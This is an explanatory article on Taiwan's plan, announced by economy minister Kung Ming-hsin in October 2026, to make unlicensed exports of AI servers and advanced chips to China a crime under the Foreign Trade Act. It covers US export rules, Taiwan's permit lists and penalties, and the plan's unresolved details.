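# Taiwan's plan to prosecute unlicensed exports of AI servers and advanced chips to China

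## AI servers, Taiwan's role in making them, and how exports are controlled

An AI server is a computer for training or running AI models, built around several accelerator chips such as Nvidia's B300. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced of these chips, and Taiwanese firms assemble most of the servers. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the strongest chips, or servers containing them, to China. As of June 2026, an unauthorised shipment of AI chips from Taiwan to China was not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026). In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced a plan to make such shipments a crime. *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the plan included five-year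 prison terms. The plan had not taken effect by early December, when *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Taiwan was still weighing wider controls.

### From chip to server

To train a model, a company feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output improves. Running the finished model takes similar arithmetic on a smaller scale, repeated for every answer. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Because most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, an accelerator chip can do many thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Most accelerators descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first designed to draw images in video games, and the industry still calls them GPUs.

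Nvidia released the B300 chip in 2025. It combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, with stacks of fast memory beside them so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. A standard server holds eight B300s, along with ordinary processors that schedule the work and links that let the eight chips exchange results. Data centres install these servers by the thousand. News reports sometimes use "B300" to mean the whole server. *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (Associated Press, 2026) does this in reporting on a smuggling case in the port city of Keelung. The distinction between chip and server matters for export control because a rule that covers only chips would leave out the computers that contain them.

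Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) fabricates them by building up circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. It then cuts up the wafers, mounts the processor pieces beside memory stacks that come mostly from South Korea, and wires everything together on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work, called advanced packaging, in Taiwan, though it also has chip plants in Arizona. Finally, electronics manufacturers assemble the servers by fitting the packaged chips onto boards, adding power and cooling, and testing the machines. Taipei Times (2026) names Hon Hai (better known abroad as Foxconn), Quanta, Inventec, Wistron, Wiwynn, Pegatron and Giga Computing among the Taiwanese companies in this business.

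TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also puts semiconductors at around a fifth of Taiwan's GDP. The usual figure for Taiwan's share of AI servers is also 90%. It appears in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers*, and T0@st's *Taiwan Dominates Global AI Server Supply* attributes it to a Taiwanese government estimate. That estimate dates from spring 2025 at the latest and probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble abroad. Taipei Times reported in September 2026 that these companies have plants in Taiwan, China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico. A server that Quanta or Wistron builds in Mexico never passes through Taiwanese customs, so Taiwanese export permits could affect less than 90% of the world's AI servers, though the published figures don't show how much less.

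### Item, destination, end user

A government can define export restrictions by the goods, their destination or the buyer.

Item-based controls define restricted goods by their technical specifications. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip falls under the strictest entry in the US rules if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's "performance density" is at least 5.92. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the B300, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Performance density is this score divided by the area of the silicon,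 and it stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. A companion entry covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, including AI servers, regardless of the customer.

Taiwan's export controls vary by destination. In 2025 Taiwan curbed chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but dropped the measure two days later.

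End-user controls restrict exports based on who will receive them. Taiwan used this type of control in June 2025, when it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its entity list of organisations that Taiwanese firms need government permission to do business with.

Companies can get around each type of control in a different way. After the United States restricted two Nvidia chips in October 2022, the company produced versions for China with a slower link between chips, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put them just under the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Washington closed that gap a year later by adopting the performance measures above. Restrictions on named companies may not cover businesses those companies sell. In November 2020 Huawei, by then on the US blacklist, sold its Honor business to a consortium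 tied to the Chinese government. Washington did not list Honor, which went back to buying foreign technology. Controls based on destination fail when goods go through another country first. This is one form of diversion, the trade's term for sending goods to a forbidden destination or user through a false declaration or a third country.

Governments therefore combine the methods. Most US chip rules cover specified goods going to a group of countries. They also cover companies headquartered in those countries, so exports to a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary need a licence too. Kung's plan would likewise cover a list of goods going to China.

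### US licences for chips bound for China

From 2018 the first Trump administration restricted Chinese chip technology mostly by targeting end users, adding firms such as Huawei to its blacklist. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began controlling the chips themselves. Exporters have since needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the agency has reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them by default.

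The US government has changed its chip export rules several times. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in August it approved sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. It made a larger concession in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B300 does not because its memory bandwidth is about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

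Under the January rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders and that total shipments there will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips on US soil. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) confirms that the presumption of denial remains for the same chips sent to China from any other country. This restriction directly affects Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. To qualify for the easier review, the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% import duty.

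By late 2026 few chips were reaching China under US licences. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules again the day before Kress spoke, adding licence requirements for five countries that it considers diversion risks.

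A Chinese company therefore has a lawful way to buy H200s, though both governments keep restricting it further. If it wants B300 servers in China, it has practically no lawful supplier, which helps explain why those servers appear in smuggling cases.

### How US rules apply to goods made in Taiwan

US export controls apply to a B300 server even if it goes from a Taiwanese factory to Shanghai without passing through the US. This is because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology. The rule dates from 1959, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law* that criticises its growth. The US widened the rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei's supply of chips from foreign factories, and a later version deals specifically with advanced computing.

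The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the text dated November 2024, makes that version depend on the product and its destination. The product must be of a listed kind, such as a chip above the performance thresholds or a computer containing one. It must also either be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to US controls, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of listed US technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment. The equipment criterion is very broad because advanced chip plants everywhere, including TSMC's, depend on American tools.

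The destination controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" that the goods are bound for China or another listed country, or for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. US regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the controls simply by not asking. The Congressional Research Service points out that the standard still limits a company's liability for what its customers do later. A chain of intermediaries also makes knowledge harder to show.

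If the product and destination both meet the rule's criteria, the server is subject to US regulations and its exporter needs a licence from Washington. The rule does not change Taiwanese law, which is what Taiwan's courts apply. The United States can prosecute people it arrests, fine companies with American business or cut them off from American technology, but its agents cannot search a warehouse in Taiwan on their own authority. Before the planned change, Taiwanese officials could warn a seller that a shipment might break US rules, but to bring a case at home they had to find another offence, such as falsifying documents. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Ministry of Economic Affairs planned to align Taiwan's regulations with the US rule.

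### Fines and prison terms

An exporter who breaks the rules may face an administrative penalty, a criminal one or both.

An agency imposes an administrative penalty itself, without a trial. Taiwan's Administrative Penalty Act requires the agency to establish that the person broke a legal duty intentionally or negligently. The penalty is usually a fine or a suspension of trading rights, and never includes prison. The exporter can appeal to a higher authority and then to an administrative court.

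For a criminal penalty, a prosecutor has to bring charges and prove every element of the offence in court, to a much higher standard than for an administrative fine. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, those elements normally include intent, since negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one. A conviction can bring imprisonment, and during the investigation the authorities can search premises and hold suspects before trial if a judge approves. When a single act breaks both criminal and administrative law, the criminal penalty replaces the administrative fine, though the agency may still impose other sanctions, such as a trading ban.

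The United States can pursue criminal and civil penalties for the same export violations. In July 2025 the US software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, and resolved the criminal and civil charges together with penalties of about $213 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that US law also allows prison terms and the loss of export privileges.

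The argument for criminal penalties is that smugglers can treat fines as a business cost and pass them on to customers, which they cannot do with a prison sentence. But criminal cases are harder to prove. A freight agent or sales manager may say that the declared buyer in Japan or Indonesia looked genuine, and a prosecutor who cannot disprove this may have no case, even if an agency could still have imposed a fine for negligence.

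### The Taiwanese agencies

Four bodies do most of the work of administering and enforcing Taiwan's export controls, including the International Trade Administration and Customs. The International Trade Administration, the trade agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, runs the permit system for strategic high-tech commodities, the legal category for goods and technology that need an export permit for security reasons. It also maintains the entity list and imposes administrative penalties. Customs, part of the Ministry of Finance, checks export declarations and permits against the cargo and can open or hold a shipment. Its officers see the paperwork for every container, but their checks depend heavily on the description and stated destination being true.

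The coast guard polices Taiwan's waters and harbours and investigates smuggling through them. In criminal cases, district prosecutors, whose offices correspond to the local courts, direct its investigators. The prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone and recommend a sentence, which the court can reject. In the Keelung case, they charged nine people in August 2026 and asked for the five-year maximum for four of them, the Associated Press reported.

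## What the minister announced in October 2026, and whether it is in force

The controls that Kung announced in October were not in force on 8 December 2026. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was still studying how to widen its export controls on advanced chips that day, according to *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制 龔明鑫：查出違規轉運將嚴懲* (林, 2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS. The ministry had given no starting date, and the December news coverage mentions no draft or final notice from its trade agency.

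Until the agency publishes one, the older rules apply. China is already a restricted area, a destination to which exporting strategic high-tech commodities without a license is a crime, but only for 12 categories of semiconductor wafer-making equipment. In November, 許 (2026) explained in another PTS report, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, that chips are not among the 12.

### From the first report to July

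The plan became public on 9 June, when Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that Taipei was considering much stricter controls on sales of AI chips to China. In the version Taipei Times printed the next day, the sources said the controls would apply to every customer in China, whereas the existing blacklist covered only certain companies. One source said Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of US policy and would probably restrict chips above a certain processing power. The same source said Taipei had not decided how far to go, and officials still had to settle details before senior people on both sides could approve a deal.

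The ministry replied the same evening and did not deny the story. It promised to keep strengthening its management of strategic high-tech commodities and to stay in contact with Washington about diversion. It told the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times that the starting date was still under discussion, which suggests that it was preparing new rules (林, 2026, *台灣對銷往中國AI晶片出口祭出新管制？*).

Deputy Minister Ho Chin-tsang replied again on 11 June. That evening, PTS summed up the ministry's position in a headline saying that the ministry was negotiating with the United States about controlling exports jointly.

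Kung himself answered questions on 17 June, when the legislature's Economics Committee was reviewing his ministry's budget. Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, asked whether Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China by executives of the American server maker Super Micro had gone to Huawei or SMIC, the Chinese companies that Taiwan had blacklisted a year earlier. The ministry said they had not. Chung argued that a blacklist was therefore not enough, and asked whether the government would add criminal penalties.

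Reports differ in how firm they make Kung's answer sound. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網) reported in *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制 龔明鑫說明！* (2026) that Kung said Taiwan based its controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their exports of arms and of technology with military uses. He promised only to discuss tighter rules with the cabinet and the national security agencies. Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) reported in *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026) that the ministry had already started amending the relevant laws and would move quickly, but could not settle the changes without other parts of government. Kung named the national security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance, which runs Customs.

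Without waiting for the ministry, Chung announced his own bill to amend the Foreign Trade Act on 26 June, at a press conference with the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group. The group had already held three press conferences that year to demand changes, according to *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞 鍾佳濱：將提案修《貿易法》* (李, 2026).

By 1 July Kung was talking more about the list of goods than about the law. 中央社's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單* (2026) summarises an exchange in which Chung complained that controls on exports to China covered 12 categories, while those for other restricted areas covered more than ten thousand items. Kung replied that international conditions had changed, and that the ministry would review the 12 categories and add to them as needed. He said that amending the Act involved several ministries and needed more study. The ministry could thus either ask the legislature to change the Act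 or add goods to the list under the existing Act, and Kung's October announcement was about the list.

### What Kung confirmed in October

Kung gave the interview on 12 October and Bloomberg published it on the 16th. The Liberty Times reported it in Chinese that afternoon in *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Kung confirmed that Taiwan planned to put AI servers and advanced semiconductors on its controlled-goods list. Once the measures took effect, shipping the restricted hardware to China would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act.

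Kung also linked the plan to US policy. "Some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", he said, in the English text reproduced by Tom's Hardware. He attributed this to commitments Taiwan had made in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which it signed with the United States in February. His wording leaves Taiwan free to adopt only parts of the US system. He would not say when the measures would start, according to *Taiwan beperkt export AI-chips naar China* (2026), a dispatch from the Dutch news agency ANP published by Nieuws.nl.

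Two details often reported with the announcement did not come from Kung. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the restrictions might extend from blacklisted companies to all relevant customers in China. The threshold based on processing power has weaker support, because it comes from a single anonymous person who said in June that it was likely.

The first of these would still follow from what Kung confirmed. If the ministry lists AI servers for China, a Chinese university or internet company will need a Taiwanese permit for them just as Huawei does, unless the ministry writes in exceptions. A performance threshold of some kind is also a reasonable guess, because the list has to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones, as the US thresholds do. But Kung gave no hint of the figure, and Taiwan could choose a different measure from the US.

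### A bill in the legislature

On 2 November the legislature's Economics Committee held a public hearing on a bill from ruling-party legislators. It would add an article to the Foreign Trade Act requiring permission to send certain integrated circuits, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment to China. Chung had proposed the idea in July, borrowing Taiwan's approach to protected wildlife, according to 三立新聞網's *半導體設備輸中管制不足？* (2026). The bill would also cover goods that reach China through a third place and require confiscation of illegal gains.

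The bill proposes heavier penalties than Kung's plan, which would rely on the Act's existing maximum of five years in prison. The bill allows up to ten years and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The bill's figures come from *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), in which Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄羅斯衛星通訊社) relayed reports from Taiwan's *United Daily News* and other local media. PTS confirms that the bill raises prison terms and fines but gives no amounts.

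In response, according to Sputnik, the trade agency said that the Act already authorised it to publish lists of controlled goods and areas, and that it was using this authority to study wider controls on advanced semiconductors. It added that it would respect the legislature's decision on the bill. At the hearing, Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, supported the agency's approach, arguing that the ministry could achieve most of the bill's aims by expanding its public notice, with a separate list of high-tech goods for China. Other academics said that a notice would be more flexible and leave room to add items. A researcher from the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, said that semiconductor supply chains were changing so fast that Taiwan needed legislation that could respond faster.

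If the agency is right about its powers, Kung's plan does not depend on the bill, and the ministry could publish a notice once the government agreed on its contents. Five weeks after the hearing, the ministry had not published one, which suggests the contents were still unsettled.

At the time of the hearing, the ministry described its aims more broadly than Kung had in October, citing additional supervision, export rules consistent with US law and an effective enforcement system. Two days later Chuang reported the plan to align Taiwan's regulations with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. Alignment could mean controlling the same chips and servers as Washington. It could also mean applying Taiwanese law to goods that companies make abroad with Taiwanese technology, which would go well beyond adding items to an export list. The ministry has not explained which it intends.

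### The ministry's statement of 6 December

The ministry commented again on the evening of Sunday 6 December. The financial news site Anue (鉅亨網) reported on its *晶片禁運* page that the ministry was responding to press reports that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments.

The ministry said it was studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods, based on Taiwan's commitments in the trade agreement and its powers under the Foreign Trade Act. It was discussing the plans with companies and considering their operational needs, international rules and supply chain security. The fullest account, *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上！AI晶片走私中國惹國安疑慮 台灣擬擴大出口管制* (陳, 2026), reports that the ministry also urged exporters to check their customers and the final use of their goods. The ministry had held 18 briefings on export rules for businesses that year. It was working with US authorities on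 suspected diversion, and several cases had reached prosecutors.

The statement gave no details of the wider controls. Agence France-Presse asked for details and received no answer, according to its report *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* in Hürriyet Daily News. The published accounts of the statement do not mention a start date or criminal liability, and they mention AI servers only in connection with diversion.

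There is little evidence that this was a retreat from October. The ministry was answering questions about Nvidia and had no need to repeat everything Kung had told Bloomberg. Taiwanese officials use the verb it chose, 研議, roughly "to study and deliberate", for measures they are still preparing, and reports of the ministry's position had already used it in November. English-language outlets have translated it as both "reviewing" and "studying".

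On 7 December the Taipei Times reported the statement under the headline "Taiwan mulling tighter export controls for chips". 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), a Chinese-language summary that draws on the newspaper's coverage, describes the Taiwanese plan and also reports that the server maker Gigabyte had held back some orders for Southeast Asia while waiting for export permits. It links these delays to the new US licence requirements from November, so they do not show that Taiwan had begun enforcing its planned controls.

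On 8 December, after a meeting with business groups, Kung again addressed the issue, saying that the government had tightened its work at every stage, from advice to companies to customs inspections, and would punish illegal diversion severely under the law. The existing law still applied to AI servers bound for China. When Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers in May, the charge was falsifying documents.

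### "Weighs", "plans" and "five-year prison terms"

News outlets gave quite different impressions of how far the plan had got. On the day Bloomberg published the interview, EconoTimes' *Taiwan Weighs Tougher AI Chip Export Controls on China* (2026) described Taiwan as "considering" restrictions. That was too cautious for October, because the responsible minister had stated on the record what the government intended to do. The description was fair in June, when the only sources were anonymous and the ministry would say little.

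Other headlines overstated the announcement. Tom's Hardware put "five-year prison terms" in its headline and referred to "strict new controls", which could suggest that the rules already existed and carried a fixed sentence. Its article is more accurate, saying that violators would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, once the controls take effect. The five-year maximum comes from the existing Act. Nieuws.nl used the present tense in one version of its title, "Taiwan restricts export of AI chips to China", although the text below it describes controls still in preparation.

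The evidence best supports the word "plans", as long as the reader is also told that there is no starting date. The minister, Kung, has committed the government to listing AI servers and advanced chips, but the ministry has not yet announced a list. "Is studying" accurately describes the ministry's work in December, but used alone it leaves out Kung's commitment and makes the plan sound more tentative than it is.

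### What the government has not decided

Besides the starting date, the most important missing detail is the technical description of the goods covered. Kung named no chip or server models. If Taiwan adopted the main US threshold, its controls would cover both the B300 and the older H200. Taiwan also has to decide whether to copy the US figures once or update its list each time the United States changes them.

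The choice affects ordinary trade as well as smuggling. More than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and parts for information and communications products, according to 商傳媒. Most chips in phones, cars and household appliances are far less powerful than AI accelerators, so a high threshold would not cover them. A broad entry for integrated circuits could require permits for a large share of Taiwan's sales to China. Kung said in July that wider controls would affect the interests of industry and needed assessment across ministries, 俄羅斯衛星通訊社 reported.

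The ministry has not said how it would treat permit applications. Putting an item on the controlled-goods list requires exporters to get a permit but does not ban the export, so the effect depends on how often the trade agency grants permits. The agency could refuse applications by default or judge each one separately, and it could also require proof of a US licence first. If it granted permits freely, the main change would be that smugglers who failed to apply could face prison.

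It is also unclear whether the plan would cover exports to Hong Kong. The Taipei Times reported that the suspects in the May case had allegedly sent at least one batch of servers there via Japan. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Taiwan, however, has separate statutes for dealings with Hong Kong and mainland China, so a notice that named only the mainland might not cover the city. In the reported parts of his interview, Kung referred to China but did not mention Hong Kong.

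Taiwanese companies' factories in China could complicate the list further. At the June committee meeting, Chung said Taiwan had controlled wafer-making equipment to keep the technology from China, but had not controlled chips because Taiwanese firms were sending them to their own plants in China for assembly and selling the finished products to the United States. A server maker that still works this way would need to know whether it could send advanced chips to its Chinese plant, and whether each shipment would need a separate permit. An exemption would protect that business, but smugglers could falsely declare such plants as their destination, and inspectors would have to check that the finished machines left China.

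## When the Foreign Trade Act makes an export a crime

Exporting strategic high-tech commodities from Taiwan without a permit breaks the Foreign Trade Act, but it is a crime only if the goods are going to a restricted area. For any other destination, the exporter faces an administrative penalty. China is a restricted area only for twelve kinds of chipmaking machine. To make unlicensed shipments of AI servers to China a crime, as Kung intends, the ministry would therefore have to both put the servers on the controlled-goods list and make China a restricted area for them.

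### The permit rule and its penalties

The legislature last amended the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) in December 2019, and that version is in force. Article 13 prohibits exporting strategic high-tech commodities without permission. Exporters must also declare the intended use and end user truthfully, and may not change either without permission. Under the same article, the ministry announces which goods count as strategic high-tech commodities and which destinations are restricted areas.

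The penalties depend on the destination:

| Article | Conduct | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Exporting to a restricted area without permission | A criminal court | Up to five years in prison or a short detention, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both |
| 27-1 | The same conduct | The trade agency | A trading suspension of one month to one year, or loss of registration as an exporter |
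| 27-2 | Exporting to any other destination without permission | The trade agency | A fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a trading suspension of one month to one year, or loss of registration |

Article 27 also covers two less common acts. The first is rerouting goods to a restricted area before they reach Taiwan, after Taiwan has issued an import document for them, and the second is diverting imported goods to the production of nuclear, biochemical or similar weapons. Article 27-2 prohibits the second act in almost the same words, but where both articles apply, the criminal penalty in Article 27 takes priority.

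Anyone who carries out the illegal export, including an employee or agent, can be guilty under Article 27. If they acted in the course of their work, the court can also fine the employer up to NT$3 million.

Kung's plan would add the threat of prison and give investigators the powers that come with a criminal case. It would also require the trade agency to suspend or deregister an exporter under Article 27-1, whereas the agency can choose to impose only a fine under Article 27-2. The maximum fine would not change, because it is the same for the crime and the administrative violation.

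For a large server maker, the suspension could cost far more than the fine. An eight-chip B300 server sells for several times NT$3 million, and a suspension stops the company's imports and exports for at least a month. Under Article 31, a suspended company can still complete deals it made beforehand if the trade agency has verified them. A company that loses its registration must wait two years to register again. If a company objects to either sanction, the agency has 20 days to decide.

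Fines can exceed both NT$3 million limits if the offender gained more than that. Taiwan's Criminal Code lets the judge raise the fine up to the amount gained, and the Administrative Penalty Act gives agencies a similar power.

### What "up to five years" means

Under the Act, a court can impose up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million for one offence. Tom's Hardware reported the fine in October as about US$92,500, which is a conversion at roughly NT$32.4 to the dollar. Article 27 sets no minimum, so a judge can choose a short sentence or only a fine.

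Under Taiwan's general sentencing rules, a convicted exporter could quite possibly avoid prison. If a crime carries a maximum of five years or less, an offender sentenced to six months or less can usually pay a daily sum instead of serving the time. Article 27 qualifies because its maximum is five years. Judges can also suspend sentences of up to two years for people without a recent prison record. The bill that the legislature's Economics Committee discussed in November would set a ten-year maximum, which would remove the option to pay instead of serving time, though a judge could still suspend a short sentence.

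### Twelve kinds of machine

The ministry names the restricted areas in a public notice. The 2022 version lists Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria, but for China the restriction covers only twelve kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers. Four of them apply, develop, strip or expose photoresist, the light-sensitive coating chipmakers use to print circuits. The others are etching machines, ion implanters, deposition equipment, rapid thermal processors, chemical mechanical polishers, cleaning equipment, dryers and electron microscopes. All other strategic high-tech commodities sent to China follow the rules for non-restricted areas.

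The accounting firm EY Taiwan described the same limit in its January 2026 trade newsletter, and PTS reported in November that it still applied. A company that sends an etching machine to Shanghai without a permit therefore risks a criminal trial. If it sends a different item on the controlled-goods list, the harshest penalties it can face under the Act are those in Article 27-2.

The limit dates from a decision to relax the rules. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) reported that the ministry still classed China as a restricted area and proposed to change this for everything except the twelve kinds of machine. It described the change as removing criminal liability. Kung's plan would bring that liability back for AI hardware.

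Russia and Belarus are not restricted areas, but Taiwan has had a separate list of goods controlled for export to them since the invasion of Ukraine. According to Global Sanctions, a first violation of those controls brings a fine of NT$1 million, a third of the maximum.

### Whether AI servers already need a permit

Under the ministry's notice, goods can become strategic high-tech commodities because of what they are or because of who will use them and how.

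AI servers do not seem to be on the lists as a category, since Kung would have little reason to add them if they were. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* also reported in June that Taiwan required licences for chip shipments to Huawei and SMIC but not to the wider Chinese market. In May, when the first alleged smugglers were in custody, the trade agency warned other exporters about the American controls on AI servers. It also reminded them of their general duty under Taiwanese law to declare the use and end user of strategic goods truthfully, the Central News Agency reported.

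A powerful AI server could fall outside Taiwan's existing control lists because of how they measure computing performance. The lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose main entry for computers counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, which scientists use for precise simulations. AI models mostly use much shorter numbers, and Nvidia gave the B300 little 64-bit capacity. An eight-chip B300 server performs about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while the Wassenaar threshold is 70 trillion after a weighting for the type of processor. The server therefore probably falls outside the entry. An H200 server does much more 64-bit arithmetic and may exceed the threshold, in which case it would already need a permit. EY recommends that exporters who are unsure ask Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute to assess the product.

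Unlisted goods still need a permit if the buyer might use them to make weapons. The notice lists several warning signs. The clearest is a buyer on the entity list, but others depend on the exporter's judgment: a customer who will not explain what the goods are for, a freight company named as the final recipient, or an unusual price or route. EY gives the example of a small bakery ordering a sophisticated computer. An AI server bound for an ordinary Chinese internet company would not normally trigger this rule.

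### Who can change the rules, and how fast

The ministry can make both necessary changes itself, because Article 13 lets it announce the controlled goods and the restricted areas, which it publishes in the same notice. It could first add AI servers and advanced chips to the general list of controlled goods, then add them to the twelve kinds of machine for which China is a restricted area. If it took only the first step, exporters would need a permit, but those who exported without one would face fines and suspensions rather than criminal charges.

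Taiwan could also create a separate list of goods controlled only for China, as Ching-Fu Lin proposed at the November hearing. It already has special lists for Iran and North Korea, which include goods it does not control for most other destinations. A list for China would not require permits for AI servers sent to the United States or Europe. But it would do less to prevent diversion, since a smuggler who declared a buyer in Japan would need no Taiwanese permit and would have less paperwork to falsify.

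The ministry issues the notice, but Article 4 requires it to consult other ministries on matters they are responsible for. In June, Kung mentioned the need for such talks.

The usual procedure takes about three months. In November 2025 a ministry official told the Taipei Times that the ministry reviews its two main lists every year, publishes proposed changes for 60 days, considers comments from industry and then issues a final notice. Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2025) records that the ministry announced the 2025 changes on 17 November and that they took effect 86 days later, on 11 February 2026. On the same timetable, a draft published in mid-December 2026 would take effect in March 2027.

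The ministry can sometimes move faster. On 5 November 2026 it amended the lists for Iran and North Korea with immediate effect, according to the register of new rules on its website, though it may have consulted exporters beforehand. The same page shows that it allowed only two weeks for comments on an unrelated draft about energy reporting. Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act also lets agencies skip advance publication in urgent cases. But if the new rules took effect suddenly, server makers would have to stop deliveries they had already promised or obtain permits for them at once.

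Widening the restricted area would also affect goods made outside Taiwan. Under Article 13, strategic high-tech commodities bound for a restricted area need permission to pass through a Taiwanese port or be stored in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone. If China became a restricted area for AI servers, this rule would cover a server that a Taiwanese company built in Southeast Asia and shipped to China through Kaohsiung. Without permission, customs could detain the server on the ministry's behalf, and the ministry could confiscate it or send it back.

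The Act also contains emergency powers that could stop exports, but they would not produce the result Kung described, because violating the resulting restrictions is not a crime. Article 5 lets the ministry restrict trade with a particular country on national security grounds, with the cabinet's approval. Article 6 lets it suspend exports for several reasons, including international cooperation. Within a month of publishing either kind of measure, the government must ask the legislature to ratify it. Under Article 28, companies that violate such a measure face a warning, a fine or a trading ban.

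The legislature could instead write AI servers or advanced chips into the Act and set new penalties. That would take longer, because a bill has to pass committee and three readings, and the ruling party does not have a majority. Once passed, the changes could take effect almost immediately. The 2019 amendments took effect two days after the president promulgated them. The ministry can decide what the existing penalties cover, but only the legislature can raise the five-year maximum.

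Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States does not make unlicensed exports a crime either. Under Article 7 of the Act, an agreement that requires a change in Taiwanese law takes effect only after the legislature has acted. The ministry can use its existing powers under Article 13 without waiting for the legislature.

### One server, two buyers

Suppose a Taiwanese exporter sends one B300 server directly from Taipei to Shanghai without a Taiwanese permit, but declares the goods, buyer and destination correctly.

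If the buyer is an internet company not on Taiwan's entity list, the exporter probably breaks no current Taiwanese export control. The B300 server does not appear to be on the controlled-goods list, and nothing about this buyer suggests weapons production. At most, the trade agency might try to use Article 17, which forbids traders to damage Taiwan's reputation, but that also brings only administrative penalties. The shipment would still need an American licence under the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

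If the buyer is Huawei, current rules require a permit because Huawei is on the entity list. An exporter that ships the server without one can be fined NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspended from trading or stripped of its registration. Nobody can go to prison for the unlicensed export itself, because China is not a restricted area for AI servers. A prosecutor would need evidence of another crime, such as forged documents, and there is none in this example.

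Under the planned rules, sending the server to the internet company would be a crime. Those responsible could face up to five years in prison and a fine, and the trade agency would have to suspend or deregister the exporter. Sending it to Huawei would be the same crime with the same maximum penalty. Criminal liability would no longer depend on the entity list, though the list would still matter if the exporter applied for a permit.

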